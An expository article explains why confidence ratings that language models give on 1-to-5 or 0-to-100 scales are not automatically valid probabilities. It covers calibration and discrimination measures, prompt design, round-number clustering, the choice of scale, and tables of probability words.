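# Converting ordinal self-report ratings into probability-like belief states in language model systems

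## Ratings, probabilities and belief states

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers often want to know how far to trust one of its answers. An easy way to find out is to ask the model to rate its confidence that the answer is correct, either on a scale of 1 to 5 or in words ranging from "unlikely" to "almost certain". Software then converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1 and treats that number as a probability. If the number is low, the system may add a caveat, look the answer up, or decline to answer. The rating format comes from opinion surveys and the arithmetic from probability theory, and a number converted from a rating is not automatically a valid probability.

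Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The model answers 1932 and rates its confidence 4 out of 5. The software converts this rating to a probability of 0.75 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. Neither the answer nor the rating is enough to show that 0.75 is the right number. The bridge did open in 1932, but the answer would have been just as correct if the software had stored 0.6 or 0.95. Another programmer might divide 4 by 5 and store 0.8, and the model's reply gives no reason to prefer either method.

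### Ordinal and interval scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of this difficulty in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which sorted scales by the changes one can make to their numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Mineral hardness is the classic example. A harder mineral gets a higher number, but the step from 3 to 4 need not match the step from 4 to 5. Replacing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 2, 10, 11, 500 therefore loses no information. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so the only changes that lose no information are multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant.

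The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* places probabilities on an "absolute" scale, which permits no relabelling, so 0.75 and 0.8 are different claims. A five-point rating can be relabelled in any way that preserves the order of its points. A mapping from ratings to probabilities therefore has to add information that the rating doesn't contain. In machine learning, *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification* (Vargas, Gutiérrez and Hervás-Martínez, 2019) likewise notes that ordered category labels carry no metric information. Its models treat each category as a range of a hidden continuous quantity and learn the boundaries from data.

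Averages also depend on the numbers assigned to the categories. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) compares two groups of minerals with hardness 2, 3, 4 and 3, 3, 3. Both average 3. Replacing each number x with 2 to the power x preserves the order but changes the averages to 9.3 and 8. Stevens objected even to using the midpoint of a category, because that assumes the even spacing that is in question. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals and taking the midpoint of the fourth gives 0.7, a third candidate value for the same rating of 4.

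Stevens conceded that "illegal" averages of ordinal ratings often lead to fruitful results, and that they mislead only to the extent that the steps are unequal. Larroulet Philippi argues that the split between ordinal and interval is too coarse. A researcher may know, for example, that no step is three or more times as large as any other, which rules out many relabellings. Confidence ratings probably fall between ordinal and interval in this way. Hardly anyone would accept a mapping that put "almost certain" at 0.3, but ruling out such absurd values still leaves 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8 as candidates.

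Some prompts try to link ratings to probabilities by stating a probability range for each point on the scale. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models sorted their confidence in their own earlier answers into ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a probability range of 0.1. This helps by giving each rating an intended meaning, but only a comparison with outcomes can show whether a model uses the classes as instructed.

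Coding answers as 1 to 5 goes back to the psychologist Rensis Likert, for whom Likert-style scales are named. In *A Simple and Reliable Method of Scoring the Thurstone Attitude Scales*, Likert, Roslow and Murphy (1934) assigned the values 1 to 5 to the options, from one extreme of agreement to the other, and added up each person's values over many statements. They also tried a more elaborate set of weights and found essentially the same results. This supports using the simple values to rank people by their totals, but not to convert a single rating into a probability, because that conversion depends on the spacing between the options.

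### Coherence and calibration

Any increasing rule whose results stay between 0 and 1 produces a probability-like score. A probability has to satisfy more than that.

One requirement is coherence, which means that the numbers for related claims must fit together. In the simplest case, the numbers for a claim and its negation must sum to 1. The usual defence of this rule is a betting argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey. In the entry's example, an agent believes both a claim and its negation to degree 0.51. The agent will therefore pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays, so the agent spends $1.02 to receive $1 and loses two cents whether or not the claim is true.

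Coherence depends on the mapping as well as the ratings. Suppose the model rates "the bridge opened in 1932" at 4 and "the bridge did not open in 1932" at 2. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 gives 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1. Dividing by 5 instead gives 0.8 and 0.4, which are incoherent because they sum to 1.2.

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, based on how likely it is to appear in the text. A credence, the philosophers' term for a degree of belief, applies to a whole proposition, so the model's probabilities can't directly replace a rating. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) explains this difference and proposes asking the model "Is it the case that p?", adding up the probability of all affirmative replies, and dividing by the total for affirmative and negative replies together. If "yes" has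 probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, and no other reply counts as either, the credence is 0.75. This method is sensible, but it does not guarantee coherence, because the credences for p and its negation come from two different questions and the definition does not require them to sum to 1.

Coherence is also cheap. A system that gives 0.9 to every answer and 0.1 to every negation is perfectly coherent on that score even if half its answers are wrong. For decisions the number has to match the world as well, and this is calibration. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, state the condition as

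Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C

where C is the score and Z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Of all the answers that receive 0.75, three quarters should be correct. That is what would make the stored number right, and it is a fact about a group of answers; the one about the bridge cannot have it alone.

Whether a probability is calibrated depends on the group of questions used to check it. Suppose answers rated 4 are correct 95% of the time on geography and 55% of the time on tax law, with equal numbers from each subject. Assigning that rating a probability of 0.75 is then calibrated over the mixture but wrong for both subjects. Errors of this size can change whether the system should answer. If a correct answer is worth $10 to the user and a wrong one costs $20, answering gains $2.50 on average when 75% of answers are correct but loses $3.50 when 55% are.

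### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. A toy example shows how it differs from calibration. A model gives five answers a rating of 5, and four of them are correct. It gives another five a rating of 4, and two of them are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers with similar scores into groups and averages the gap between score and accuracy, weighted by group size:

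ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and acc(b) and conf(b) are that group's accuracy and mean score. If the software stores 1.00 for a 5 and 0.75 for a 4, the gaps between accuracy and mean score are 0.20 and 0.35. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.275.

The Brier score skips the grouping and averages the squared error of each answer:

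Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − z_i)²

where c_i is the score of answer i and z_i is 1 or 0. A wrong answer stored at 1.00 contributes 1, and a correct answer stored at 0.75 contributes 0.0625. The ten answers average 0.281, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can earn by storing 0.5 every time.

Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

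AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

The toy case has six correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher rating in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher rating in 2. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.708, compared with 0.5 for chance.

Now keep the ratings and change only the mapping:

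| Stored for a 5 | Stored for a 4 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.708 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.708 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.450 | 0.425 | 0.708 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.500 |

The first three mappings preserve the order, so AUROC, which depends only on order, does not change, but calibration ranges from perfect to very poor. In the last row, a constant score equal to overall accuracy has zero ECE but gives no information about which answers to trust, a problem that Wang and colleagues warn about.

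Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves the general result that a strictly increasing mapping does not change AUROC or any trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. The mapping must be strictly increasing because one that merges two ratings creates ties. For example, Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google, answered about a quarter of a set of grade-school science questions correctly while stating high confidence. A fitted increasing curve cut its ECE from 0.687 to 0.030 but could not improve its AUROC of 0.516. The corrected scores therefore indicate fairly well how often the model is wrong, but they barely help identify which answers are wrong.

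Sometimes the opposite happens, and the order is useful but the numbers are not. Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, scored answers by the geometric mean of their token probabilities, which always lies between 0 and 1. For one model, the score averaged 0.648 while 7.3% of the answers were correct. Yet AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across the models and document collections they tested, so the ranking carried some information. Because they reasoned that such a score was never an estimate of the probability of being correct, they used ECE and the Brier score only to describe its scale and based their comparisons on rank-based measures, a caution that also suits raw ratings.

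### From one number to a belief state

Engineers borrow the phrase "belief state" from the theory of planning under partial observability, which deals with agents that cannot see the true state of the world directly, such as a robot with a noisy camera. There it has an exact meaning:

b(s) = P(s | history)

For every possible state s, the belief state gives the probability of s in light of everything the agent has observed and done so far. The probabilities sum to 1 over all the states, so coherence comes built in. When a new observation arrives, the agent multiplies each b(s) by the probability of that observation in state s and rescales the results to sum to 1. (If the world itself can change, the agent first works out how each state is likely to have moved.)

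A stored 0.75 contains much less information than this. It gives the probability of 1932 but leaves the other 0.25 unassigned, and how that 0.25 is divided affects how the system should respond to new evidence. Suppose the system finds a web page that dates the opening to 1934, and that the probability of finding such a page is 0.8 if 1934 is the true year and 0.1 otherwise. Two belief states that both match the stored 0.75 can then give different results. If the system had assigned 0.20 to 1934 and 0.05 to all other years combined, the probability of 1932 drops to 0.31. If it had assigned 0.05 to 1934 and 0.20 to the others, the probability of 1932 drops only to 0.56.

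In language model systems, "belief state" is used more loosely for any stored representation of what is true, and how strongly, that later outputs depend on. A single number can serve as a belief state in this sense, though not as a full distribution over the possibilities. Software can store and use such a number whether or not the model itself believes anything, which is disputed. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text generally has no beliefs, because its internal states are optimized to fit the training data rather than to be true, but that a model further trained for truthfulness might well have them.

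### What a rating can be about

Calibration requires an outcome to compare the score with, and not every rating has one. The bridge example is easy because the model rates whether its own answer is correct, and someone can look up the year. A model can also rate a statement that someone else supplies. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) distinguishes stating confidence in one's own answer from rating a proposed answer. Both have outcomes that can be checked, but a mapping from ratings to probabilities that suits one may not suit the other.

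The rated statement may itself be about a probability, which can be confused with the model's credence in the statement. Hofweber and colleagues point out that believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France is not the same as believing that there is a 99% chance of Paris being in France. Similarly, if a model rates "the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%" at 5 out of 5, it would be a mistake to store 1.0 as the probability of rain.

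Agreement ratings are further from probability. "Strongly agree" with "the city should build more bridges" expresses an attitude, and no later event will show that the statement was correct. Even the attitude can be hard to infer from the rating. Likert and colleagues had to discard statements such as one proposing that all countries reduce compulsory military training but not eliminate it, because people who wanted to abolish such training and people who favoured it might both disagree. A system that converted both groups' disagreement to 0.25 would record the same belief for people with opposing views.

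Ratings of inner states, such as how calm or curious the rater is, have no outcome that anyone can check independently. Without an outcome Z to compare with C, one cannot compute an ECE or Brier score, and 0.75 on such a scale is only a position between its two ends. One can still test whether the ratings are stable or predict behaviour.

A prompt's wording does not always show which kind of rating the system is getting. Some prompts in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) ask for the "probability" that an answer is correct, others ask for the "confidence", and one asks for a probability between 0 and 10. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reply to that last prompt is a rating, even though the prompt calls it a probability.

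The rater is usually the model, but sometimes it is a person. For example, a tutoring program may ask a student how sure she is of an answer and use her rating to choose the next exercise. The arithmetic is the same, but the student's ratings and the model's ratings need to be compared with outcomes separately.

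## How a model is asked to rate itself

A confidence rating begins with a prompt. Whoever writes the prompt has to decide whether the model rates itself before or after answering, whether the rating comes in the same reply as the answer, and what scale the model may use. For the bridge question, a typical prompt might read:

> Question: In what year did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?
> Your earlier answer: 1932
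> How likely is this answer to be correct? Reply with one whole number from 0 to 20, where 0 means no confidence and 20 means complete certainty. Do not explain.

Changing these details can change the rating while the answer stays the same. *Calibration Is Not Enough* measures this with a robustness score, where higher means steadier. Stated confidence scored 0.986 when the researchers reworded only the request for an answer, and 0.913 when they varied the request for the rating.

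### Before or after the answer

The prompt above asks for the rating afterwards, but a system can also ask in advance. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the model first sees only the question, with an instruction not to solve it, and gives its percentage chance of success. Once it has answered, another prompt asks how probable it is that the answer is correct. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that these ratings estimate different probabilities:

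before: P(c = 1 | x)
after: P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ)

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct, x is the question, z is the model's written reasoning and ŷ is its answer. Suppose a model gets the bridge question right in seven attempts out of ten. The ideal rating is 0.7 before it answers, but afterwards it depends on whether the model wrote 1932 or 1934. A mapping fitted to ratings made before answering may therefore be wrong for ratings made afterwards.

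Asking a model to rate its confidence after it answers usually works slightly better than asking before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two approaches on 1,800 questions per subject area. In nearly all settings, the later rating was better calibrated and better separated correct answers from wrong ones. The gains were largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal difficulties that aren't obvious from the question.

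It is less clear whether the rating should come in the same reply as the answer. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, normally asked for both at once, but also tried moving the confidence step to a second turn with four models. On a set of trivia questions, AUROC fell for three of the models (from 0.769 to 0.714 for Qwen2.5) and rose for the fourth. The models' answers also changed a little between set-ups, so the timing of the rating may not explain the whole difference.

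A separate request for a rating also has to attribute the answer to someone. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six models multiple-choice questions and placed the same proposed answer either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's. On average, the models rated the answer 0.18 higher as their own when they gave a percentage, and 0.27 higher when they chose from seven phrases running from "very low" to "very high". The researchers spaced the phrases evenly between 0 and 1, so 0.27 is more than one and a half steps. They suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's, which requires nothing extra and lowered ECE on average with both formats.

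### Numbers, words and labelled bands

Yoon and colleagues used ten labelled classes nearly identical to those in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, with "Likely", for example, covering 0.6 to 0.7. They also tested the phrases without the ranges, and plain probabilities such as 0.95 without any classes. Their results for these formats allow 14 comparisons, from seven models on two sets of questions. (This leaves out Qwen3's thinking mode, whose results with the labelled bands match another model's in every cell and look like a copying error.)

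Removing the ranges changed ECE by at most 0.066, in either direction, so the printed ranges seem to add little to the phrases. Plain probabilities raised ECE in 12 of the 14 comparisons, in one case from 0.042 to 0.184, and Yoon and colleagues consider them unsuitable for reliable confidence estimates. But AUROC was higher with plain probabilities in 10 of the 14. A developer who plans to correct the calibration with a fitted increasing mapping might therefore do better with plain probabilities, since the mapping will not improve the order of the ratings.

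Other comparisons are less favourable to numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it gave a number up to 5. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models rated their answers both on ten labelled classes and from 0 to 100. AUROC ran from 0.53 to 0.65 with the classes and from 0.51 to 0.68 with the numbers, ranges too similar to favour either format. On one set of exam questions, though, Gemma 4 31B gave 100 to more than 98% of its answers, so a mapping from those ratings to probabilities could do little to distinguish them.

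### Round numbers

Gemma's behaviour is an extreme case of a known pattern. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models mostly stated their confidence in multiples of 5, between 80% and 100%. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, studied this pattern in more detail by changing the scale.

Dai and Wang used six main models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two LLaMA-4 models and two Qwen3 models. The questions came from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Each model gave its answer and a whole-number confidence rating in one reply. Only the numbers on the scale changed; the lowest always meant no confidence and the highest always meant absolute certainty. Dai and Wang rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest number allowed and dividing by the width of the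 range, which turns a 4 on a 1-to-5 scale into 0.75.

On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers, and one used only 15. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did. Both ratings overstated the model's accuracy, and the higher rating came with the lower accuracy.

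Irregular ranges weakened the preference for round numbers without removing it. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of ratings, although they are only 7 of the 36 whole numbers in that range. Between 9% and 21% of ratings fell clearly outside the range. On scales such as 0–73 and 14–86, multiples of five still accounted for more than two thirds of replies.

The models still gave ratings near the top of the scale when its bottom was raised to 60, although the change should have spread the ratings out because 60 now meant no confidence at all. On the 60–100 scale, the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered 3.1% of the range, or little more than one point. Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often round numbers occur in training text. In two models whose token probabilities they examined, most of the probability on the 0–100 scale fell on multiples of five.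 This is consistent with their explanation, but also with the models having learned to copy how people talk about confidence.

### Is a 0–20 scale better?

Dai and Wang recommend a scale of 0–20, because it did best on a measure they take from signal detection theory, the study of how well people tell a signal from noise. The measure, meta-d′, describes how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones:

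meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

H is the share of correct answers with a rescaled rating above a cut-off, and F is the share of wrong answers above it. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. If 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones are rated above the cut-off, meta-d′ is about 1. Dai and Wang divide meta-d′ by d′, which is meant to measure performance on the task itself, and call the result metacognitive efficiency.

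The cut-offs are 0.9 and 0.95. For each scale, the table lists the ratings that count as high confidence, the average efficiency over seven models (the main six and Llama-3-8B), and the average ECE over the main six.

| Scale | Ratings above 0.9 | Ratings above 0.95 | Efficiency | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–20 | 19–20 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
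| 0–50 | 46–50 | 48–50 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–100 | 91–100 | 96–100 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

On the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, only the top point counts as high, because a rating must be above 0.9 of the maximum. A model that is about 95% sure can give 95 out of 100 or 19 out of 20, and both count as high. On the 0–10 scale it must choose between 9 and 10, and a 9 goes into the same group as a 0. The poor results for the two short scales may therefore come from the cut-offs, which would make them weak evidence about whether models can use a short scale.

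A further problem with the efficiency ratio is that Dai and Wang compute both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings, using the same formula with different cut-offs. Normally only meta-d′ comes from the ratings, and d′ comes from the task, for example from how well a listener tells a faint tone from silence. Because d′ measures performance on the task, it should not depend on the confidence scale. Dividing their meta-d′ by their efficiency recovers the d′ they used, and for LLaMA-4-Maverick this d′ rises from about 1.81 on the 0–5 scale to 2.01 on 0–100, although the model's accuracy hardly changed.

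Neither problem rules out a real advantage of 0–20 over 0–100, since the cut-offs fall in similar places on the two scales. ECE needs no cut-off, and it was lowest on 0–20 for all six main models. But ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.082 on 0–100 to 0.054 on 0–20 with ten groups of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with ten groups of equal size. LLaMA-4-Maverick's improvement also shrank, from 0.033 with equal-width groups to 0.003 with equal-size groups. AUROC would be the natural way to settle this, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale.

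The comparison was repeated with more random sampling, with a prompt casting the model as a skilled forecaster, and with the endpoint labels reversed. GPT-5.2's efficiency was 0.03 higher on the 0–20 scale each time. The difference is therefore repeatable, but these checks use the same calculation as the original comparison and so have the same problems.

The cut-offs also complicate the results for unusual ranges. GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 on the 0–100 scale to 0.69 on the 60–100 scale. A rating of 95 rescales to 0.95 on the first scale and 0.875 on the second, so it can drop out of the high group even if the model gives the same rating. Dai and Wang interpret a small fall in efficiency on the 0–97 scale as evidence that 100 is a strong anchor. But this scale also moves a rating of 90, the most common from both LLaMA-4 models, into the high group, because it rescales to 0.93 instead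 of exactly 0.9.

The findings that hold up are based on counting replies: the clustering, the overstated top ratings, the ratings outside the range and the failure to spread out on 60–100. One point in favour of 0–20 also holds up. GPT-5.2's ratings on MMLU were about as varied as seven equally common values on that scale, compared with three on 0–100. The extra variety can improve a mapping if it is related to correctness, but 0–20 has not been shown to produce better confidence ratings.

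### Other comparisons of scales

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested the 0–20 recommendation while developing a way to make models withhold doubtful answers. They gave GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, more than 14,000 factual questions, many of them obscure, from a set called PopQA. They asked for confidence on a scale of 0 to 1, 0 to 20, 0 to 100, or 0% to 100%. Across these scales, the Brier score ranged from 0.34 to 0.36 and ECE from 0.38 to 0.41, and the 0–20 scale was not the best on either measure. Rewording the prompt also made little difference.

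This is good evidence that the scale mattered little for that model on those questions, but weaker evidence that scales never matter. The model was wrong about 62% of the time, and its ratings were so inflated that a constant 0.5 would have given a better Brier score in every format. Zong and colleagues did not report AUROC, so a difference in how well the formats ranked correct answers above wrong ones could have gone unnoticed. Ratings on the 0–20 scale correlated slightly more closely with the model's token probabilities (0.59, against 0.54 or 0.55 for the other formats), which hints at such a difference.

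Studies of rating scales have found mixed results for models that judge other models' work. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, asked four judges to rate their confidence in their verdicts from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Calibration was better on the 0–100 scale in six of eight comparisons, and both exceptions came from the same model. The two scales differ only by a factor of 100, so a difference in calibration must come from how models handle the numbers. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models gave grades instead of confidence ratings, and their grades agreed best with human grades on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale.

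For opinion questions, the number of points on the scale seems to matter mainly when it is very small. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points on survey questions. The models' answers matched human answers much less closely on the 2-point scale than on the longer scales, which all gave similar results. No scale length is best for all these tasks, so a developer has to try a few on their own model and questions.

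### Midpoints and the order of options

Human raters often avoid the ends of a scale, and models sometimes do the same when they grade. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which model evaluators compressed their scores towards the middle. It examines the same effect in clinical scoring, where a middling score for a severe case could cause a screening programme to miss it.

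Confidence ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had models grade students' answers and rate their confidence in each grade from 1 to 10. After rescaling these ratings and pooling them with scores from token probabilities, they found that 86% of the values were above 0.8 and fewer than 1% were below 0.2. A confidence rating of 5 out of 10 is therefore rare enough to be a warning, even though a model may give an essay the same rating by default.

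The order of the options can also affect a model's answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) gave models survey questions with the response scale in its original or reversed order. After the researchers mapped the reversed answers back to the original scale, the average answers differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.8 of a step on a five-point scale. The models favoured options that came later in the list. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies models' tendency to side with the user, found mostly small order effects in models' verdicts, except in GPT-5 mini, where they reached 23 percentage points on yes-or-no questions.

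A model may also tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. Personality questionnaires guard against this by including reversed items, so that someone who agrees with "I stay calm" should disagree with "I am easily upset". *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) scored 56 models separately on the two kinds of item. It concludes that the models' apparent consistency came from response bias rather than stable traits. A system that stored such agreement ratings as beliefs could record that the model is both calm and easily upset.

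*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) reduces the effect of a lean towards high numbers by asking for agreement from 1 to 7, asking again with the scale reversed, and averaging the results after turning the reversed ratings back. If the lean produces 0.70 one way and 0.50 the other, the average is 0.60. This works when the lean is equally strong in both versions, which can fail near the ends of the scale, where a rating has no room to move further. Averaging also doesn't correct overconfidence, because an overconfident model will choose "certain" whichever number stands for it.

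## Giving each rating a fixed number

Once a model has given a rating, software has to turn it into a number. The quickest method is to assign each rating a fixed number in advance. A developer can do this without checking any of the model's answers, but the numbers may not match how often the model is right.

### Linear rescaling and midpoints

Linear rescaling is the rule that turned a 4 out of 5 into 0.75 for the bridge answer. For a rating r on a scale from l to u:

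score = (r − l) / (u − l)

The midpoint rule instead cuts the range from 0 to 1 into equal bands, one per rating, and stores the middle of each band:

score = (r − l + ½) / (u − l + 1)

On a five-point scale, linear rescaling gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, while taking the midpoints of five equal intervals gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The two methods differ most at the ends, where linear rescaling gives probabilities of 0 and 1, which represent certainty.

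An invented example shows how much this can matter. A model answers 1,000 questions and rates its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Answers | Share correct | Linear score | Midpoint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 140 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The model gets 68.8% of the answers right. With one group per rating, linear rescaling has an ECE of 0.108 and a Brier score of 0.2035. Midpoints reduce these to 0.044 and 0.1916. AUROC is 0.694 either way, because both rules keep the ratings in order. More than half of the ECE under linear rescaling comes from the answers rated 5, which get a score of 1 although 60 of the 400 are wrong.

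A score of 0 or 1 also prevents later evidence from changing the score. In the earlier example, the web page that dates the bridge to 1934 is eight times as likely to turn up if that is the true year as if 1932 is. If the system has stored 1 for 1932, it has stored 0 for every other year, and multiplying 0 by the strength of the evidence still gives 0. The probability of 1932 therefore stays at 1 however many such pages the system finds. If the system had stored 0.9 for 1932 and 0.1 for 1934, one page would lower the probability of 1932 to 0.53.

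Midpoints avoid this problem. They are also better calibrated in this example, but mainly because the invented model is overconfident at the top of the scale and midpoints pull every score towards 0.5. If 98% of the answers rated 5 had been correct, the linear score would have been off by 0.02 and the midpoint by 0.08. The choice makes little difference on longer scales, where a rating of 100 out of 100 becomes 1 under the linear rule and 0.995 under the midpoint rule.

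The midpoint rule is better justified when the prompt gives a range beside each option. If the prompt defines "Likely" as 0.6 to 0.7, then 0.65 is a reasonable summary of that definition. With a bare scale of 1 to 5, the developer invents the ranges, such as 0.6 to 0.8 for a rating of 4, and they never appear in the prompt.

### When the steps are unequal

Both rules assume every step up the scale adds the same amount. In the example, accuracy rises by 0.15 at each of the first three steps and by 0.20 at the last. These steps are nearly equal, but the difference is enough to reverse a comparison.

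Suppose the developer wants to know which of two batches of 100 answers from this model is more reliable. The model rates every answer in batch A at 4. In batch B it rates 52 answers at 3 and 48 at 5. With the accuracies in the table, batch A should contain 65 correct answers and batch B about 67. But batch A scores higher under both rules, with an average linear score of 0.75 against 0.74 for B and an average midpoint of 0.70 against 0.69.

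Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated it as metric, as if it came from an interval scale. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can produce reversals like the one above, indicate differences where none exist, and miss real ones. Averaging many ratings does not fix these errors, and the metric analysis itself does not reliably reveal them.

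In *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) point to another problem besides unequal steps, which is that groups can differ in how widely their underlying views vary. For example, suppose confidence is a position on a line and the cutoffs between ratings are one unit apart, so that 4 covers everything from 3.5 to 4.5 and 5 covers everything above that. Two models have normally distributed positions with the same average, 4. The first model's positions have a standard deviation of 0.5, and its ratings average 4.0. The second model's have a standard deviation of 2, and its ratings average only 3.67, because very high confidence can't score above 5 while low confidence can score all the way down to 1. After linear rescaling, the second model looks less confident by 0.08, although the two are equally confident on average.

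Liddell and Kruschke recommend the ordered-probit model, which estimates the boundaries between categories on this hidden line from the data. This improves comparisons between groups of ratings. However, it does not produce a probability of being correct, because a position on the line is no more connected to right and wrong answers than the original rating was.

### Tables of probability words

When the rating is a phrase such as "very likely", a developer can look up its value in a table. Intelligence analysts made such tables long before language models existed. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a senior reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then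 asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They started again from five numbers and found a phrase for each:

| Phrase | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | ± 6 |
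| Probable | 75% | ± 12 |
| Chances about even | 50% | ± 10 |
| Probably not | 30% | ± 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | ± 5 |

An analyst who follows the chart first settles on about 75% and then writes "probable", so a reader with the same chart can recover the number. Nothing makes a language model choose its words this way unless the prompt includes the chart. Kent had trouble getting human colleagues to follow the chart, and his own usage was inconsistent. He lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not" but elsewhere in the essay explains it as about one chance in four.

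Other tables are based on asking people what number a phrase suggests and averaging their answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined four earlier studies into a table of 115 phrases, which gives "almost certain" 0.92, "probable" 0.68, "likely" 0.66, "possible" 0.46 and "unlikely" 0.20. Some guesswork remains in the table, because the researchers reduced the ranges reported in one study to midpoints and linearly rescaled another study's ratings from a scale of 1 to 7.

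The combination also produces odd results. "Absolutely certain" gets 0.92, the same as "almost certain" and less than "certain", which gets 0.96. The values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 0.85, so if a system stores "likely" for a claim and "unlikely" for its negation, as a sensible speaker might, the two numbers are incoherent because they should sum to 1.

### How people read the words

Averages don't show how much readers disagree. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), studies of how people use and understand "possible" have found values from 17% to 89%. People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe.

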